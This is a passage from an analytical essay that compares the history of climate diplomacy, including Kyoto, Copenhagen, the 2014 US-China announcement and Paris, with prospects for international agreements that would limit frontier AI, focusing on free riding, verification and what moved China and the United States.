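# Climate change diplomacy as an analogy for international coordination on AI risk

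## The comparison and the climate history behind it

Climate change diplomacy is the negotiation among states over limits on greenhouse gas emissions. It began in earnest around 1990, runs mostly through the United Nations, and is best known for the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. China and the United States, the largest and second-largest emitters, both resisted common limits for years and later accepted commitments of some kind, though the United States has since left the Paris Agreement twice. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now study this record for clues about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The same two countries lead in building these systems, and no treaty limits what either may build.

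These writers defend or dispute an argument by analogy that because powers that once refused climate limits later accepted common commitments, the leading AI powers, which refuse common limits now, may do the same. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by a climate practitioner, gives the clearest version. The practitioner recalls that climate campaigners for years saw China as a wrecker, with good reason, because Beijing refused binding targets and contributed to the collapse of the 2009 Copenhagen summit. China now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined. The practitioner concludes that a government that is no natural ally can still act constructively, and that writing it off early on AI could be the worse mistake.

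The convergence a treaty negotiator wants, however, is for a state that refused a rule to accept and follow a limit that others also follow. A country can build solar factories and a great deal of clean energy for commercial reasons without accepting such a limit, and the same essay acknowledges that China is still the largest emitter by far.

One government that changed its mind is enough to support the argument if "may" means only that a refusal need not be permanent. A forecast about AI would also require the climate and AI cases to be alike in what caused the change of mind, what states gain by refusing, how well they can check on one another, and how much time they have.

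For the analogy to hold, whatever moved governments to act on climate must also be present for AI. If cleaner air at home and a promising export industry moved Beijing, for example, a government would need a comparable domestic reason to restrain its AI companies, and it is not obvious what that would be. The incentives look worse for AI. Nobody ever claimed that fossil fuels would cure cancer, as *Notes from the other existential risk* puts it, whereas the people building AI expect large benefits and are pursuing them. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025), an essay by a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, adds that the earlier dispute over China's climate duties never carried the national security fears that now surround AI.

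Compliance is also harder to check for AI than for emissions. Outsiders can estimate a country's carbon dioxide emissions fairly well from the fuel it burns, but software leaves no comparable evidence. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found that verification is a dominant worry in proposals for AI agreements, and that several scholars focus on advanced chips because inspectors could count them. Governments needed twenty-one yearly conferences to reach the Paris Agreement, and few people who worry about frontier AI think they have two decades.

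### The climate record in brief

The Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Climate Talks*, a running timeline, covers most of the main steps:

- **1988:** Two UN bodies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess climate science for governments; its first report came in 1990, and the IPCC's *Timeline* (2023) records that the UN General Assembly then decided to start treaty talks.
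- **1992:** States agree the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in Rio de Janeiro, with an aim and a regular meeting of members, the Conference of the Parties (COP), but no emission targets.
- **1997:** The Kyoto Protocol requires developed countries to cut emissions by an average of 5% below 1990 levels and requires no cuts of developing ones, China and India included.
- **2009:** States fail to agree a successor to Kyoto in Copenhagen; the conference, IISD (2009) reported, decided only to "take note" of an accord that the United States, China and three other countries had drafted.
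- **2015:** States adopt the Paris Agreement, under which each sets its own target and all report on progress and face periodic review, a method known as pledge and review.
- **2001 to 2026:** The United States abandons Kyoto in 2001, joins Paris in 2016, leaves on 4 November 2020, returns on 19 February 2021 and leaves again on 27 January 2026, the Paris dates being those of the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

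The treaty's text determined the timing of the American exits. Under the withdrawal article, which United Nations (2025) quotes in its notice of the second exit, a party may give notice once the agreement has been in force for three years, and it leaves one year after that. President Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017 but could not file the notice until November 2019, so the exit took effect the day after the 2020 presidential election. By the second withdrawal, the three years had long passed, so the process took only twelve months.

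The second departure also goes further than the first. In January 2026 Trump ordered the country out of 66 international organisations and treaties, including the 1992 framework convention and the IPCC, according to *STATEMENT* (2026) from the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group. The exit from the framework convention takes effect on 27 February 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The United States is therefore still formally a member in December 2026, but it sent no official delegation to that year's conference, COP31, in Antalya, Turkey. American governors and members of Congress went anyway and promised that their country would rejoin the Paris Agreement, according to *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026).

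### Free riding, public goods and depth

Economists call a stable climate a global public good because it benefits every country, including those that did not help provide it. A government that closes its coal plants pays the whole cost but receives only a small part of the benefit, since the rest goes to other countries. If it instead keeps its plants open while others close theirs, it benefits from their restraint without paying for its own. This is called free riding, and it does not require bad faith, since a government may sincerely want the climate protected and still prefer that others act first.

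Grey and Segerie (2025), in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe the same temptation among AI developers. A company gains when its competitors invest in security, because the whole industry becomes less vulnerable, but it would rather not pay for its own. Similarly, a country gains when others restrict dangerous capabilities but would like to keep its own. Grey and Segerie therefore expect too little spending on safety, even where everyone accepts that more would be better.

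Treaties are meant to overcome free riding, but the number of countries that join is a poor guide to whether they do. Nearly two hundred countries have joined the 1992 framework convention, which set no specific cut for any of them. A better measure is depth, which is how far an agreement makes states do what they would not have done without it. Depth is hard to observe because nobody can see what would have happened without the agreement. For example, the European Union's carbon market, which began in 2005, makes polluters hold permits under a shrinking cap. Emissions from the sources it covers have fallen by roughly 47%, according to the World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026). The scheme's depth is only the part of that fall that recessions and cheaper wind power would not have caused anyway.

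Under the Paris Agreement, each state sets its own target, so a government can join by promising what it already planned to do. If many governments did this, the climate record gives less reason to expect AI powers to accept limits that require them to give something up.

### Which AI risks, and who holds the frontier

People who make the comparison are mostly concerned with large dangers that cross borders, rather than biased hiring software or faulty chatbots. One is loss of control, where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Another is misuse, such as using AI to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. A third is military use that upsets the balance between armed powers and makes war between them more likely.

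Misuse is the easiest of these to fit into the climate analogy, because the harm can cross borders. In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign policy think tank, pointed out that two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, had found security holes that experts had missed for decades. It expected Chinese models to follow soon, and noted that a model built in either country can do catastrophic damage anywhere. Military use fits the analogy badly, because a country that holds back on military AI may fear that it is giving its neighbour a military advantage, which cutting emissions does not do.

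Very few organisations build frontier systems. *Notes from the other existential risk* contrasts a handful of laboratories and "a dozen or two states that matter" with billions of emitters, and suggests that this might make AI the more tractable problem. The leading countries are also close in capability, with American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones according to Finke (2026) in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Grey and Segerie, however, list a greater diversity of actors among the reasons AI is harder to govern than the climate. The two claims about numbers are compatible if *Notes from the other existential risk* counts only the builders of the most advanced systems, while Grey and Segerie count everyone who can build or adapt a capable one. The second group grows as the technology spreads, so the advantage of small numbers may not last.

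Governments have so far met mainly at a series of AI summits, beginning at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The third, in Paris in February 2025, ended with a non-binding declaration that the United States and Britain declined to sign.

### Opposite lessons from one record

Climate campaigners, AI policy researchers, lawyers and China specialists have all compared AI diplomacy to climate diplomacy, but they draw very different advice from it. Much depends on when their account of the climate talks ends. In December 2015, when almost every government had agreed to the Paris Agreement, the talks looked like a slow success. By January 2026, the United States, the largest historical emitter, had left the agreement for the second time.

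Those who are hopeful about the comparison treat the climate treaties as something to build on. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* argues for a binding AI treaty on that model. The World Economic Forum article recommends the carbon market as a model instead. It says AI governance is still where climate policy was before anyone capped emissions, with national AI strategies in more than 60 countries and voluntary safety commitments from hundreds of companies.

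*The Tragedy of AI Governance*, published on the law and security policy website Just Security, calls the climate crisis the prime example of global institutions handling collective action problems badly. It adds that most states are wary of regulating AI firmly in case innovation moves elsewhere, a problem closely related to free riding. Perlo criticizes the climate conferences almost as harshly but draws a call to action from them. Governments began climate talks before the science had settled, and Perlo wants AI negotiators to do the same while avoiding Kyoto's mistake of exempting China, which helped turn American politicians against the deal.

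Specialists on China tend to look at who sustained the cooperation. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that joint climate work depended on sponsorship by top leaders and shrank sharply once Trump withdrew it, so work on AI should rest on universities and private foundations instead. That may well protect research, but it is less clear how it would produce limits on AI, which only governments can accept. Li Shuo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in WRI's *Climate Diplomacy with Chinese Dimensions*, observes that major powers once treated climate as an area of cooperation but now see it as a source of economic tension. That leaves less goodwill from climate diplomacy for AI coordination to draw on.

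### Arms control and the limits of analogy

AI researchers most often draw comparisons with arms control, especially nuclear arms control, and less often with climate diplomacy. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that nuclear models dominate proposals about catastrophic risk and international security. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, is an especially popular model. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) also uses security agreements as its case studies. Arms treaties are attractive models because they bind rivals who fear each other and often provide for inspections.

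Neither arms control nor climate diplomacy covers the whole problem of AI risk. Finke surveys six arms treaties alongside the Paris Agreement and the treaties that protect the ozone layer, arguing that AI combines features of both groups. It might kill a very large number of people, as nuclear and biological weapons might, and limiting it would mean giving up short-term economic gains, as pollution controls do. Arms control is therefore the better model for reassuring a military rival, and climate diplomacy for sharing the economic losses of restraint.

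The nuclear literature is ahead of the climate literature on the methodological question of how far such borrowing can go. Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful even where the two cases differ a good deal. Scholars can take from it concepts, warnings about what failed, or the courage to discuss proposals that would otherwise sound extreme, but copying a policy outright requires close similarity. Hatz also passes on two cautions from historians of the field, that nobody can rerun history to see what else might have happened and that a single case is weak evidence for a general rule. Both apply fully to a forecast about AI based on how two governments behaved over one environmental problem.

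Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) gives a practical version of the same advice. The company, itself a large AI developer with a stake in how governments regulate the field, brought together experts on bodies such as the IPCC, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Civil Aviation Organization. It concluded that choosing the most fitting institution matters less than the functions that somebody must perform for AI: managing the gravest risks, setting common standards, building scientific agreement, and widening access to the technology. History also gives a reason for caution about copying institutions. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, points out that states adopted the nuclear controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones available. An institution therefore reflects the bargain that produced it, and a copy would bring the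 results of that bargain into a field where the bargain may be quite different. It is more useful to ask what the IPCC did for governments that they could not do alone, and who could do that for AI, even if the answer looks nothing like the IPCC.

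## How China and the United States came to accept climate commitments

The Paris Agreement rested largely on a bargain between China and the United States, which had spent most of the previous twenty years blaming each other for the lack of one. Each government had refused for reasons that people at home found convincing, and those reasons did not simply disappear before 2015.

### China's case for development first

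China settled its position before the treaty talks had properly begun. *The evolution of China's climate change policy* (Lai, 2021) summarises the guidelines for environmental negotiations that four Chinese ministries and agencies agreed in 1990. Under these guidelines, no country should sacrifice economic development for the environment, and no government should interfere with another's use of its natural resources. Rich countries should pay for the treaties and supply the relevant technology to poorer countries below the market price because, in China's view, they had caused the damage. Much of this entered the 1992 framework convention as the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which all states share a duty but richer and historically larger polluters owe more.

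China also refused mandatory cuts and outside monitoring. During the Kyoto talks, its negotiators suggested that it would make no commitment until it reached a "medium level of development", at around $5,000 per person. Their position was defensible, since China's emissions in 1990 were only half of America's. They also had a political motive, because the Communist Party based much of its claim to rule on economic growth. According to *Sino-American Climate Diplomacy* (Tu, 2022), Chinese policymakers and academics generally saw emission controls as a liability for the economy. But China willingly used Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism, which let rich countries meet part of their targets by funding projects in poorer ones, and had approved 255 projects by the end of 2006.

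### The Senate's two conditions

On 25 July 1997, less than five months before the Kyoto conference opened, the U.S. Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution, named after the Democrat Robert Byrd and the Republican Chuck Hagel. The Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) records 95 votes in favour, none against and five senators not voting. The resolution was not binding, but a treaty like the one planned for Kyoto needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate, so the vote showed President Clinton that a treaty that did not meet the resolution's terms would fail there.

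The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) gives two conditions for signing a climate agreement. The United States should not sign an agreement that set new limits for developed countries unless developing countries also took on specific, scheduled commitments in the same period, and it should not sign one that would seriously harm the American economy. The senators listed China first among the exempt developing countries, and predicted that developing countries' emissions would overtake those of rich countries as early as 2015. The first condition did not require equal cuts, so a scheduled promise to slow the growth of emissions might have met it.

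The Kyoto Protocol did not commit any developing country to limit its emissions. Todd Stern, who worked on climate in the Clinton White House and later served as President Obama's climate envoy, said in an interview that the protocol was "dead on arrival" in the United States (Georgetown University, *Todd Stern*, 2019). Clinton never submitted it to the Senate. Bush then rejected it in his *Letter to Members of the Senate on the Kyoto Protocol* (2001), repeating the Senate's objections that it exempted developing countries and would damage the economy. The letter says the protocol exempted 80% of the world, including China and India, and cites the Senate's 95-0 vote as proof of a consensus.

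China's exemption was probably only part of the reason. Stern recalls a great deal of opposition in Congress to any climate agreement, even one that included China. But the exemption made the protocol very hard to defend, even for Democrats who wanted action on climate.

### How each refusal fed the other

An American senator could say that cuts at home were pointless while China's emissions kept growing, and a Chinese official could reply that the United States would not go first even though it was the richest country and had emitted far more over its history. The Asia Society's *How U.S.-China Cooperation Spurred Global Momentum on Climate Change* calls this "mutual scapegoating" and blames it for most of the poor results over fifteen years.

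Tu points out that when Bush abandoned Kyoto, American pressure on China vanished, and Beijing could wait and see for several years. Bush had justified leaving by citing China's exemption, but his decision made that exemption easier for China to keep. The case for the exemption meanwhile weakened, because China overtook the United States as the largest emitter in 2006.

According to a history of the talks in The Wire China, both governments also feared that emissions cuts would slow their own growth and give the other a competitive advantage. Opponents of AI limits in Washington or Beijing can make the same argument by pointing to the other country's laboratories.

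### Copenhagen

By 2009 China and the United States had both softened their positions. China's five-year plan for 2006 to 2010 required a 20% cut in the energy used per unit of economic output. In November 2009, shortly before the Copenhagen conference, the Chinese government promised to cut carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of output, by 40 to 45% between 2005 and 2020. A country can meet such a target while its total emissions rise, if its economy grows fast enough. President Obama wanted an agreement, but one in which every country, rich or poor, would set its own voluntary target.

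Stern explains that developing countries would not accept legal duties, and that the United States would not accept them unless China did. The Danish hosts saw this early and planned a political agreement first, with a legal one to follow, but somebody leaked their draft in the first days of the conference, and many developing countries were furious.

According to Legal Planet (2015), China's only official side event in Copenhagen presented a scholarly argument that the country still had "carbon space" left by historical standards, while the United States and the European Union had already used up theirs. On the last day, Premier Wen Jiabao stayed away from the leaders' meeting and sent an official who had no authority to negotiate. The Los Angeles Times' *China, U.S. relationship key in climate agreement* (2015) reports that the Chinese side tried to remove emission targets even where they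 applied only to rich countries.

Obama then walked uninvited into Wen's meeting with the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa. In Stern's account, China gave way on two points within about an hour. It agreed that developing countries would let others examine their emissions reports, through a procedure called "international consultations and analysis", and that they would lodge their pledges with the UN rather than only announce them at home.

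The Copenhagen Accord failed because other governments rejected it as unfair, too weak and improperly drafted behind closed doors, though Western politicians blamed China. Milkoreit argues in *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change* that these governments also had little reason to trust the Americans. The United States had shaped the Kyoto Protocol, signed it and then dropped it, which made an American president's promise less credible in 2009 than it would have been in 1997.

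### The 2014 announcement and the joining of Paris

China moved unevenly towards agreement after Copenhagen. At the Durban conference in December 2011, its negotiators said for the first time that they could accept a legally binding deal, if developing countries received different treatment. In June 2013, Obama and President Xi Jinping met at Sunnylands in California and agreed to limit hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in air conditioners that also warm the climate. But in Warsaw later that year, China and its allies organised a walkout of 132 developing countries.

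John Kerry, who had become Secretary of State in 2013, asked Stern in January 2014 what the two countries should do next. Someone on Stern's team suggested that the presidents announce their Paris targets together when Obama visited Beijing that November. Stern doubted that China, which still led the developing countries, would want to make a joint announcement with the United States, but he put the idea to Xie Zhenhua, China's chief climate negotiator, in February. Kerry raised it with Xi.

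Goodell's *How a deal was sealed* follows the next nine months. The first Chinese response was polite but unenthusiastic. Obama wrote to Xi in March. In June the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed to cut carbon pollution from power plants by 30% by 2030, which let American negotiators show that their government could act without Congress. Chinese officials said in July that a deal might be possible in 2015. Obama wrote again in September, and later that month Vice-Premier Zhang Gaoli told him in New York that Xi had decided to go ahead. China presented its numbers only in the last week of October. The Americans wanted China's emissions to peak before 2030, but learned that the Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Communist Party, had already approved 2030 as the date.

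On 12 November 2014 the two presidents announced the following:

- **United States:** net greenhouse gas emissions 26 to 28% below their 2005 level by 2025.
- **China:** carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030, with an effort to peak earlier, and about 20% of all energy, not only electricity, to come from non-fossil sources by the same year.

The White House fact sheet on the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation* describes these as targets. The announcement itself, which the Augusta Free Press reprinted, is more guarded. Each country "intends" to reach its figure and will make "best efforts" to do better. The Americans insisted on including China's energy goal because they feared critics would otherwise say that China had promised to do nothing for sixteen years. In return, China got language preserving the distinction between rich and developing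 countries.

The announcement surprised nearly everyone because nothing had leaked. Stern told NewsChina in *Cooler Relations (II)* that more than 180 countries had put forward targets by the time the Paris conference opened, and he considers the announcement the most important single event leading up to the conference. In March 2016 Obama and Xi promised that both countries would join the new agreement. They did so together on 3 September 2016 in Hangzhou, and the agreement took effect two months later. Obama joined on presidential authority alone, without a Senate vote, although people often call this a joint ratification.

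### What moved the two governments

American negotiators and journalists most often cite smog as the reason China came to accept climate commitments. The Wire China reports that pollution nearly halted life in Beijing and other cities in the winter of 2013, and that people began to protest and complain online. A joint study by the World Bank and the Chinese government in 2014 estimated that air pollution cost up to $300 billion a year. Coal produces much of the smog and much of the carbon dioxide, so burning less of it reduces both, as the Carnegie Endowment (2014) noted a month before the joint announcement. Kerry said in Paris that American negotiators had seen China's environmental problems and tried to appeal to its self-interest, and The Diplomat (2024) calls the smog the opening that the United States needed.

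The dates fit less well than this suggests. China made its carbon-intensity pledge in 2009 and softened its position at Durban in 2011, before the worst of the smog, and it led the Warsaw walkout some months after the smog peaked. Air pollution also gives a government no reason to make promises to other countries, since it can close coal plants without making any. Pollution explains why limits on coal became acceptable in China, but it does much less to explain why Beijing announced them jointly with Washington.

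Action against smog, a visible harm, also helped the climate because the same chimneys emitted greenhouse gases. AI also does visible harm, through fraud for example, but a government can prosecute fraud without limiting the most capable systems. A government worried about its hold on power may want to control what chatbots tell people, but that does not limit capabilities either. Cyberattacks that use frontier AI are a closer counterpart to smog, because restricting access to dangerous capabilities would reduce both the damage at home and the risk abroad. But a government under attack may decide that it needs stronger AI of its own.

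China's clean-energy industry may also help explain why the country accepted climate commitments. According to the Asia Society, non-fossil generating capacity grew by about 73% between 2010 and 2014, and in 2014 alone the country added about 21 gigawatts of wind power and 11 of solar. Companies that make this equipment benefit when other countries promise to cut emissions. A treaty could also help China's leaders overcome resistance from industries that stood to lose. The Economist's *Raise the green lanterns* compares it with China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001, which leaders used to force through reforms that powerful groups at home opposed.

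Tu, however, observes that Chinese policymakers mostly saw emission controls as a burden until Paris. Tu thinks Beijing turned foreign pressure into a reason to build the world's largest clean-energy market. If so, the industry's influence was partly a result of the commitments. That influence may better explain why China stayed in the agreement after the first American withdrawal than why it joined.

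Companies that sell safety testing or monitoring equipment would gain from limits on AI, and a leading laboratory might welcome rules that smaller rivals could not afford. But solar manufacturers grow as coal shrinks because their panels replace it, whereas a company that tests frontier systems earns its money from the laboratories that build them and has no obvious interest in their building fewer. A true counterpart to solar power would be a safer kind of AI that customers preferred to the dangerous kind.

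Falling costs of wind and solar power made the 2014 targets more achievable, but the American case suggests that they were not decisive. Milkoreit describes how cheaper renewables created a business lobby in favour of climate action, and how a growing number of fossil-fuel companies came to support a global agreement, at least in words. The Senate nevertheless remained opposed. In AI, falling costs mostly make restraint harder, because cheaper computing makes it easier to build a dangerous system. It would help if making AI safe, or checking on other countries' laboratories, became cheaper without much loss of performance.

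Many accounts credit the private channel between Kerry and Xie. Wang and Bland write in *Four lessons from 30 years of US-China climate cooperation* that the two men primarily drove the diplomacy behind the 2014 statement. Stern, who is not a neutral source, gives more weight to his own relationship with Xie. They had dealt with each other since March 2009 and met, by his estimate, more than a hundred times. They visited each other's home towns and went to a baseball game in Chicago. In his telling, Kerry came in four years later as a powerful sponsor who set up a joint working group and took the proposal to the Chinese leadership. Goodell's account shows that neither channel could settle much. It took two letters from Obama to get a decision, and Xie could not change a date that the Standing Committee had fixed.

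Kerry's return as climate envoy under President Biden came close to testing how much the personal ties mattered. He again negotiated with Xie, but they achieved much less. David Victor, a political scientist quoted by The Wire China, said in 2022 that the people on both sides knew and liked each other and wanted to do more, but the wider relationship did not allow it. Stern himself says that countries act on their interests and that trust only improves the odds of finding common ground.

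A channel like this is easier to reproduce for AI than the other causes of the climate commitments. It needs envoys who stay in their jobs for years, have their leaders' confidence, and can explore a deal without leaks. Stern and Xie mostly used their hundred meetings to find out which of the other side's objections were real and which were bargaining positions. A similar channel might help considerably with AI, since each government has to guess how far the other would go, but it would not make a government willing to accept limits if it wasn't already.

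According to The Wire China's sources, Xie believed that China's conduct at Copenhagen had hurt its standing with other developing countries, particularly the Pacific island states. The South China Morning Post reports that analysts saw China's shift at Durban partly as an attempt to repair its image.

Lai is more sceptical, because Western pressure was intense both from 2009 to 2011, when China softened its position, and from 2012 to 2014, when China hardened it. Pressure alone therefore cannot explain the change. Lai divides Chinese policy since 1990 into six periods and finds that domestic politics explains these shifts best. A new leader takes a nationalist line while securing power, then becomes more accommodating. Xi took over in late 2012 and by 2015 was secure enough to seek a role as a global leader.

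This is a useful corrective, but it rests on only six periods, and their boundaries matter. The biggest step, the joint announcement of November 2014, falls in the period that Lai calls uncompromising. Jiang Zemin also conceded nothing while leading China through the 1990s, which Lai has to explain by Jiang's concern for growth.

The effect of China's concern for its image also depended on other countries wanting emission cuts. Small island states expect to lose land to the sea, so they have strong reason to shame a large polluter. Many poorer countries, however, want more access to AI, and a great power may win more admiration from them by sharing its models than by restricting access. Concern for reputation could still encourage restraint on AI if those countries came to feel endangered by systems they had no part in building.

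### Interests, beliefs or a weaker rule

The remaining cause, and the one with the strongest evidence, is the treaty's form, which is pledge and review without legally binding targets. Milkoreit traces this form to the Senate. Because senators opposed new international duties from 1997 to 2015, Obama sought an agreement that did not need their consent, which meant one without new legal obligations for the United States. Kelly Sims Gallagher, who was on the American team in 2014, told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that the two sides often returned to the principle that commitments should be nationally determined. This principle also suited China, which had refused for twenty years to let others set its limits.

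Governments can converge on a commitment in three different ways. A government's interests may change, so that a limit it used to resist now serves them. Its beliefs may change, so that it takes the danger more seriously or expects the limit to cost less. Or the other parties may weaken the limit until the government can accept it without changing much.

For the United States, the third description fits best. According to a Columbia Law School commentary, the Bush administration, which rejected Kyoto, had sought an inclusive and flexible structure like the one Paris later provided. The European Union gave up its demand for binding targets. The American position on what a treaty should look like had hardly changed since 1997, and the rest of the world came to accept it. But the president had changed, and Obama believed climate change was dangerous and wanted to act. A new leader can reverse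 a country's policy in this way even when hardly anyone in the country has changed their mind.

China's shift was more substantial. In 2009 it resisted outside review and offered only an intensity target, which would have let its emissions rise indefinitely. By 2015 it had promised that its total emissions would peak and had agreed to join the same system of reporting and review as the United States. Its interests had changed, most clearly in coal. Milkoreit adds a strategic interest. As China's share of world output and emissions grew, the United States could expect to carry less of the burden, while China had reason to secure an American contribution before American power declined further. This would explain why the two rivals cooperated on climate while disagreeing on nearly everything else.

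As far as outsiders can tell, changed beliefs played a smaller part. China's 2007 national climate programme already acknowledged that global warming would do harm, but two years later in Copenhagen, Chinese negotiators were striking targets from the text. Xie's conviction that the threat was real gave the Americans someone to work with, but the Standing Committee still chose the latest date it could offer.

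The Paris Agreement, which both countries accepted, was less binding than Kyoto but covered far more of the world's emissions. It also addressed the complaint about China that had united the Senate, so the two countries had not just waited for a weaker rule. It is unclear whether the agreement would have satisfied Byrd and Hagel. Biniaz points out in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?* that their resolution, by its own terms, applied to every later climate agreement, yet it seemed to play no part when the Trump administration and the Senate considered whether to stay in Paris.

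Anyone hoping for an AI agreement should therefore be clear about which of these events they expect. A weaker rule is the quickest to arrange, because the United States and China could each publish limits that their own laboratories already observe. Stopping either country from building something it wants to build would require a change in its interests or beliefs. The climate case offers only one fairly good example of such a change, in China, and it owed a lot to an unusual overlap between the problems of air pollution and climate change.

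Because Obama had joined without the Senate's consent, a successor could leave without it. Victor saw the problem within weeks of the 2014 announcement, when he told Goodell that nobody yet knew whether this was "an Obama climate agreement or a US climate agreement".

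## What climate commitments achieved and how they were reversed

An agreement that a new president can leave may still have been useful before then. The record since 1992 is poor on emissions and better on projected warming, but it is hard to attribute either result to the treaties.

### Emissions since 1992

Global greenhouse gas emissions reached 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, according to the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) annual Emissions Gap Report, as summarized in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year after that. These rates imply that annual emissions in 2025 were roughly 65% above their 1990 level. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

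Emissions growth may now be ending. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a 0.4% fall in carbon dioxide from fossil fuels this year. Much of that fall is due to the war in Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which cut oil use. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) notes that the margin of error still allows a small rise. Total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from deforestation and peat fires, will reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes.

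### What Kyoto changed

The Kyoto Protocol is easier to evaluate than the Paris Agreement because some countries had binding targets and others had none. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) found that all 36 countries that fully participated in Kyoto's first period, from 2008 to 2012, complied, though nine needed credits from abroad. But Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at their 1990 level, and their emissions had dropped far below it when the Soviet economy collapsed, years before anyone drafted the protocol.

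Aichele and Felbermayr (2012) estimated that Kyoto targets lowered a country's domestic emissions by about 7% compared with what it would have emitted without them. They found no reduction in its carbon footprint, which also counts the emissions from making the goods it imports. Countries that accept targets may differ from those that refuse, so the economists used membership of the International Criminal Court to help isolate the targets' effect. Membership suggests that a country is inclined to join treaties but should not itself affect emissions.

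Maamoun (2019) also arrived at about 7%, using a different method. Almer and Winkler (2017) compared each large emitter with a weighted mix of countries without targets whose emissions had previously followed the same path, and found little evidence of any effect. Kyoto probably reduced emissions somewhat, but part of the reduction may have come from dirty production moving to countries without targets. An AI limit that covered only some countries would face a similar problem, because a company can rent computing power abroad.

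### Projected warming before and after Paris

Defenders of the Paris Agreement usually point to projected warming. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), the draft pact that governments considered at COP31, says the agreement "is working" and cites a fall in expected warming from more than 4°C, in some pre-Paris projections, to about 2.6°C. UNEP's estimate for when governments adopted the agreement is lower, at 3 to 3.5°C, according to Tap chi Moi truong's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*.

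The 2.6°C estimate also assumes that governments do everything they have promised. UNEP publishes a second estimate based only on policies already in place. The table shows both. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), and the 2026 figures come from AP's *US is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026) and from Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who helped write the latest report.

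| UNEP report | Warming by 2100 if governments keep their pledges | Warming by 2100 on current policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |

News reports disagree about how much worse the 2026 estimate is. AP puts the change at 0.1°C, while Harlan (2026), in *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress*, puts it at 0.3°C, probably because they measured from opposite ends of the 2025 range. UNEP attributes the change to the American withdrawal and to revised figures for past emissions. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) had warned that part of the previous year's improvement came from changes in its calculations, and that the American exit would cancel about 0.1°C of that improvement.

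Even the longer decline since 2015 is hard to attribute to a treaty. Solar and wind power have since grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts, according to UNEP. The Global Carbon Project finds that solar, wind and electric vehicles now offset about two thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause. Solar panels became cheap largely because Germany and other countries subsidised demand for them and Chinese factories then mass-produced them, and much of this happened before the Paris Agreement.

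The agreement may have helped by persuading investors that demand would last, but cheap clean power also made it easier for governments to promise cuts. UNEP sees evidence that national climate policies reduce emissions, but this doesn't show how many of those policies governments would have adopted without a treaty.

### China's early peak

China produces 32% of the world's fossil carbon dioxide, so whether the global total falls depends largely on its emissions. *China's quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid* (Myllyvirta, 2026) reports that Chinese emissions fell by 3.1% in the third quarter of 2026, the largest quarterly fall since the Covid lockdowns of 2022. Myllyvirta's data show emissions flat or falling since March 2024. The Global Carbon Project's data instead show slow growth in 2024 and 2025, followed by a fall of 0.9% in 2026.

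Some of the causes, such as the oil shock, look temporary, and others look more lasting. Generation from solar, wind and nuclear power rose by more than twice as much as electricity demand in that quarter, and electric vehicles made up 67% of car sales in September. The construction industry is shrinking, which reduces emissions from steel and cement. But China is still building coal plants at close to a record rate, although each one runs for fewer hours.

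If the decline continues, China's emissions will have peaked about six years before the date that the Standing Committee approved in 2014. In September 2025 President Xi pledged to cut net greenhouse gas emissions by 7 to 10% from their peak by 2035. This was China's first promise of an absolute cut, and it covers all greenhouse gases and the whole economy. The target is modest, and its size in tonnes is uncertain because Xi did not specify the peak's date or level.

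The United States did worse on its half of the 2014 announcement. It had aimed to cut emissions to 26 to 28% below their 2005 level by 2025. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated that emissions were only about 20% below that level in 2024, and they rose in 2025.

### Compliance and depth

China's record could mean that it tried hard or that it had chosen an easy target. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised this problem in 1996 in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, a reply to legal scholars, notably Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who had observed that states keep most of their treaties even though penalties are rare. The Chayeses concluded that when governments break rules, it is usually because the rules are unclear or the governments lack the means to comply, so advice and assistance work better than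 punishment.

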